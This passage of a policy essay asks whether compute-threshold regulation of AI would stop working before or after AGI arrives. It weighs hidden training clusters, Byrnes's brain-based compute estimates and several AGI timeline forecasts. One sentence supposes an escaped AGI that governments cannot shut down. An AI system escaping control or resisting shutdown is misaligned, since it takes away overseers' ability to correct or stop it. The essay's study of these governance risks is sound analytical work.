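Legal developers would still reach AGI before secret ones under a fixed cap on training compute, if the cap is higher than what anyone can train in secret. If the compute needed for AGI falls threefold a year, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would cut legal developers' lead over the 16-chip cluster from ten years to about a year and a half. A group with 6,600 hidden chips would reach AGI about four years before legal developers under that limit, but slightly after them under a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

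Governments that wanted no AGI would keep lowering the cap as methods improved. Legal developers would then never build it, and the first AGI could come from a hidden cluster. By definition, the crossing point would come before AGI. The cap would still delay AGI by almost ten years at the slowest rate in the table, and by longer if progress slowed because nobody had a larger model to copy. Without a cap, a company with enough chips could have started training AGI immediately in this example.

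### Byrnes's case for AGI on a gaming computer

All these estimates assume that AGI needs a very large training run. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks AGI will need very little compute because it will come from a different kind of learning method. He cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) estimates the computing power needed to match a human brain from its roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between brain cells. If each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second and a computer needs one operation to reproduce each signal, the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second. Byrnes treats 10^14 as a conservative upper limit because a computer could run the brain's learning method without imitating its cells, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it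 can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, about three years after knowledge of how to build AGI became widespread.

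Training could also take little computation. Byrnes estimates that growing from a child into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. At 10^14 operations a second, 20 years come to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The 16-chip cluster could do that much computation in under four months. California's threshold is about 1,600 times as high.

If Byrnes is right, enough hardware to build AGI is already scattered around the world, and only the method is missing. Regulation would then become ineffective once someone worked out the method, before anyone had used it to train an AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, he expects that tens of thousands of actors could then train superintelligence from scratch. He thinks knowing where all the large data centres were and what they were running would help governments only slightly. The dangerous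 research would consist of people testing small models and publishing the results, and he thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this that he calls discussing it a waste of time.

There might also be little warning. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years. A small team could do that in a few years or less, while a regulator watching power use and chip sales would see nothing unusual.

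The calculation is very uncertain, as Byrnes says. His largest doubt is that researchers may miss a principle that makes the brain efficient and use large amounts of compute to make up for it. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, but raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader pointed out that some people have memorised thousands of books. That is more than one gaming card can hold, but he stands by his overall conclusion. He also reports the writer Jacob Cannell's objection that training might take about 1,000 graphics processors because of the memory required. Governments would have a better chance of finding a cluster that size.

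*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* gives a higher brain-based estimate, in which 30 years of human learning take 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP and training AGI takes about as much compute as training GPT-4. If AGI took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the 16-chip cluster would have enough compute in about two years if the amount needed fell tenfold a year, or in 4.2 years if it fell threefold a year. So not all brain-based estimates imply that AGI is possible on a single gaming card.

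A common objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes replies that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes go undiscovered for a long time, and that the brain shows important ideas about learning are still missing. The history of AI gives him some support, since the transformer's inventors needed only eight chips. But the brain shows only that an efficient method exists, not that researchers will find it soon or that their first version will be efficient.

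His conclusion also depends on his belief that language models will never reach AGI. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported that such models do a growing share of their research, which is evidence against that belief, although people still direct the work. If language models do reach AGI first, his method might still be developed later, perhaps using those models, and cost less. It would then end compute control after AGI rather than before.

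### Control that weakens without a single point

AI regulation may stop working at different times for different uses. For example, a compute threshold could become useless against cyberattacks in 2028 and against biological weapons in 2032, while courts continued to enforce liability against banks and hospitals. This possibility fits Narayanan and Kapoor's position best, because losing control of compute would not defeat the defences they favour. Howard thinks limits on development would fail anyway, so AGI would not make an important difference to the rules he prefers either.

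Barnett partly agrees. He says some developments would only make restraint more expensive or intrusive, but he thinks enough of them together could make it impossible.

The crossing point might also never come for some capabilities. If better methods helped only developers with large training runs, as in Cunningham and colleagues' extreme model, regulators could control AGI training as long as they could find large clusters, though they would still have to worry about stolen weights.

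Regulation could still fail all at once. For example, an escaped AGI that governments couldn't shut down could make liability, product standards and compute rules ineffective.

### What different forecasts count as AGI

Whether a loss of control comes before or after AGI also depends on what AGI means. The AI Futures Project uses the term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts earlier milestones, such as the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Both dates were more than a year earlier than in their previous forecast, mainly because AI was completing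 longer coding tasks than they had expected.

In August, the AI Futures Project said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier, and clarified that they assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It added two ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder around May 2028, close to his April forecast.

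Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. Unless someone deliberately slows development by much, they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

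Metaculus, a forecasting site, has separate questions about "weakly general" AI and a full general AI system. In June 2026, its forecasters' median date for the weaker version was 23 June 2028. Their latest forecast for the full version, from an October 2025 copy of the question (Anthony, 2020), was June 2033. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria for the full version, which require a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test against a judge who is trying to expose it, among other tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is too strict because it includes robotics, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to pursue long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

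The latest dates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May that asked when most members of its panel would agree that AGI exists.

| Forecast | What must exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo); mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a substantial slowdown |
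| Metaculus, June 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | June 2028 |
| Anthony's question, October 2025 | One system that passes the conversation test, robotics and other tasks | June 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (experts); 2047 (superforecasters) |

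The 2050 figure assumes that the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions, since an AI could transform research at AI companies long before it could do nearly every office job at an acceptable price. But the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

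Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to expect AGI earlier than the survey's medians, though people who underestimate 18 months of benchmark results may still be right about obstacles that take decades to overcome.

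Ramez Naam makes the opposite case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026. He compares popular forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than AI Futures' earlier scenario or METR's extended trend predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He has little data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration changed Lifland and colleagues' minds, so the two analyses don't directly contradict each other. Mowshowitz is between them, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

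### How the date of AGI changes the order

The forecasters don't compare their AGI dates with the date when compute rules might fail, but the earlier estimates of training costs allow a rough comparison. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 or 2028, small hidden clusters will probably still be far too weak to train one. The main risks would be that AGI itself ends control, or that someone steals or publishes its weights. New chip functions would not be ready, so governments would have to use inspections, cloud records and their existing legal powers. If they failed to act in time, it would be more because they prepared too slowly than because technology had made control impossible.

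If AGI arrives around 2050, a dangerous system short of AGI has much longer to spread first. A capability that takes 10^27 FLOP in December 2026 would come within reach of the 16-chip cluster in mid-2030 if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, and in late 2034 if it falls threefold. Even if it only halves each year, the capability would come within reach in early 2039, and the survey's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by that year. Ansari's window for requiring new functions in every advanced chip would also have closed before AGI arrived. Byrnes, who guessed in 2025 that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, could also be proved right by then about a method that needs less compute.

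However, the effect of a late AGI date depends on its cause. If AGI comes late because algorithms improve slowly, the crossing points for lesser systems will also come late. The routes to an earlier loss of control have the most time to play out if existing capabilities keep getting cheaper while something else, such as poor performance on long projects, holds back AGI. A late date might also mean that language models had stopped improving and AGI needed a new method, which would make Byrnes's argument more relevant. The survey's median doesn't show which of these cases to expect.

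A late AGI would also give governments time to screen DNA orders, replace vulnerable digital signatures and negotiate inspections. Whether control lasted that long would depend on governments taking these steps before dangerous systems spread or the chip supply became harder to track.

Whether governments lose control before or after general AI can depend on how general AI is defined. Suppose that an AI able to replace human researchers appears in 2028 and governments lose control soon afterwards, but no system meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI until 2035. Lifland and colleagues would probably say that control ended when AI automated research, but under the Institute's definition it ended about seven years before AGI.

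The early forecasts also assume that nobody slows development much. If a government delayed AGI from 2028 to 2040, the compute needed to train a given capability would fall for 12 more years, weakening the government's controls. If that requirement fell threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^28 FLOP in 2028 would take about 2 × 10^22 in 2040, or less than two months on the 16-chip cluster. The research limits in MIRI's draft are meant to solve this problem.
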